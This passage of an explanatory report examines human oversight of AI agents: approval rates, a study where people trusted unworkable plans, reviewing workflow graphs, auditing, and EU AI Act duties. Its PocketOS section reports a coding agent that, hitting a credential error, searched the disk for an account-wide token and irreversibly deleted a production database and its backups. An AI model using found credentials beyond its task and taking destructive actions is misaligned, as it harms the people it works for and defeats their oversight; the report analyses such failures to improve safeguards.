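Data from ordinary use don't show whether people object as often as they should. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. Perhaps they read plans more carefully because plans are less frequent and easier to understand than shell commands. They may also reject a safe plan because they want a different design.

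More experienced users approve fewer individual actions and interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic found that new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions. Between the same groups, interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed.

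That is plausible, but most interruptions may have little to do with safety. People interrupted most often to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow or doing too much (17%). The data also come from late 2025 and early 2026, before dynamic workflows, and 16 agents in the background are much harder for one person to follow than a single conversation.

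#### People trust plans that can't work

Reviewing a plan before the run requires fewer decisions than approving every action. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether reviewing the plan helps. In the study, 248 people used an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as setting an alarm, booking flights and paying a credit card bill. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could approve or correct each action, some could do both, and the rest could do neither.

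Participants who took part in planning were no better at telling good plans from bad ones. The clearest failure came in a currency task, where the plan put two transactions into a single step although the agent could perform only one action per step. Without an edit, this plan never succeeded, yet 80–89% of the people who had to use it unchanged trusted it. When people could edit the plan, the success rate rose to only 10–13%, although a tutorial had explained the one-action rule.

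On average, editing also worsened all three plans that were already perfect. In the alarm task, the success rate was 95% without human involvement and 75% when people could edit the plan but not the actions.

Checking the agent's actions helped when its mistakes were easy to recognize. In the travel task, the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, and letting people correct its choice raised the success rate from 6% to 23%. Taking part also increased participants' workload.

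The agent used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is now very old. A newer model would write better plans, but they wouldn't necessarily be easier to review, because the remaining errors may be harder to spot. The participants also had little at stake beyond a bonus of five pence for each good plan or correct result.

Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, combines several of these controls in one interface, including planning together with the agent (co-planning), working on the task together (co-tasking) and "action guards" (*Magentic-UI*, 2025). The team evaluated it with benchmarks, simulated users, qualitative studies of real users and safety tests. Simulated users are convenient for testing whether the agent makes good use of help, but they don't show whether a person still reads the agent's requests after dozens of them.

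### Can a person check a graph or a script?

Supporters of workflow graphs say a readable graph makes oversight possible. Morris and colleagues want people to review the structure of a process instead of every action, because people are good at judging what a process is for and noticing when something is wrong with it as a whole. Their diagrams use lanes to show whether ordinary code, an outside system, a model or a person is responsible for each step. A reviewer could see at a glance that the refund graph leaves the policy judgement to a model.

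They also warn about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output and stop checking it. A clear diagram doesn't remove this bias. The plans in He and colleagues' study were short lists in plain language, and people still trusted one that could not work. Morris and colleagues' pilot in clinics measured how many runs finished, and the Anthropic experiment tested single commands. None of these studies measured how many errors people find in a workflow graph or script, so the claim that readable graphs improve oversight is plausible but untested.

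Length is another problem. Most people could read the seven-node refund graph in a few minutes. Foerster and colleagues' desktop plans were several times as long, and the model wrote a new one for each task, so few users would read the plan before every run.

A program could shorten the job by listing only the actions that change something outside the workflow, along with the conditions on every route to each one. For the refund tool, the list would have two entries: "amount is at most $200" and "a person approved". The supervisor can compare these with the policy without knowing how to program. If somebody removes the approval step and sends large refunds straight to payment, the second entry changes from "a person approved" to "amount is above $200". Reviewers can also look at changes instead of whole scripts. Claude Code saves the script of every run as a file, so a user can compare it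 with the previous version.

The shop can test its reviewers the way Anthropic tested the paid testers, by adding a few fake refund requests with known errors and making sure no money is sent if they are approved. The results will be imprecise at first. If the supervisor catches 18 of 20 planted errors, the true catch rate could still be anywhere from about 70% to 97%.

### The deletion of the PocketOS database

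On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* says the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was working on a routine task in a staging environment, which is separate from the system customers use.

The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* retells the incident based on the account of PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane. The agent ran into a problem with a credential and tried to fix it by deleting and recreating a storage volume. It searched for an access token, found one in a file, and sent a delete request to Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held the production data. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the same request deleted the volume's backups and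 that the outage lasted 30 hours.

Abdelwahab confirms on Railway's blog that the agent used a long-lived token from the disk. Railway's website allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but a deletion requested directly through its API took effect at once. In *Postgress volume lost*, a support thread about another volume that a customer lost on 13 April, a Railway employee explains that such deletions were immediate and permanent, as the documentation stated. Railway recovered PocketOS's data and has since extended the 48-hour delay to API requests.

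Chen and colleagues blame the deletion on a credential with too many privileges and the lack of a human confirmation step. The credential seems more important. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) describes it as a token valid for the whole account, so it worked on production systems even though the task concerned staging. With a token limited to staging, the deletion would have failed whatever the agent decided. A confirmation prompt would have helped only if somebody had read the command and realized which volume it would delete.

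A workflow graph alone wouldn't have prevented the deletion either. If one node contains an agent with a command line and access to the developer's files, the agent can find the token and call the service directly without leaving the permitted path. Auto mode is designed to block this kind of behaviour. Anthropic's examples include an agent that gets a login error and starts searching for other tokens. But a classifier can miss a case, while Railway's servers would always have rejected a deletion request made with a limited token.

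### After the run: auditing, undoing and correcting

The shop's 20 gates leave about three reversible errors a day to find afterwards. A supervisor who reads the traces of a random 30 of the 180 actions that had no gate will miss most of these errors, seeing only half an error a day on average. A program that compares every refund with the order's price and delivery date could check all 180, leaving the supervisor free to read the cases that need judgement.

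For each refund, the trace should contain the workflow version, the customer's message, the tool calls and their results, and the model's judgement with the policy rule it applied. If a person approved the refund, the trace should also show who approved it, when, and what the screen displayed. Otherwise an auditor can't tell whether the supervisor ignored the photograph of the hopper or never saw it. Morris and colleagues store such events in an append-only log, where the system can add entries but can't change old ones.

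An auditor also needs to know who wrote each entry. The step records in Schabert and Peters' study, for example, contained the model's own reports.

Finding an error is most useful while someone can still reverse it. Railway's 48-hour delay helps a customer who notices the missing database on the same day, but not one who checks once a week. The shop could hold outgoing refunds for a few hours and run its comparison during that time. Such delays make some irreversible actions reversible, so they no longer need a gate.

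Correcting one refund doesn't fix what caused the mistake. The shop also has to fix the script (and the written policy, if it was ambiguous), look for earlier refunds with the same mistake, and add the case to its tests. Claude Code users have to reload a saved workflow after editing it to run the new version in the same session.

### Legal duties

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. An approval button alone may not satisfy Article 14 if the people who press it can't understand what they are approving. Under Article 26, organizations that use a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The high-risk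 category includes many systems for hiring staff or assessing a person's creditworthiness, but an ordinary refund agent probably falls outside it. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The current version of Article 113 gives the dates that apply.
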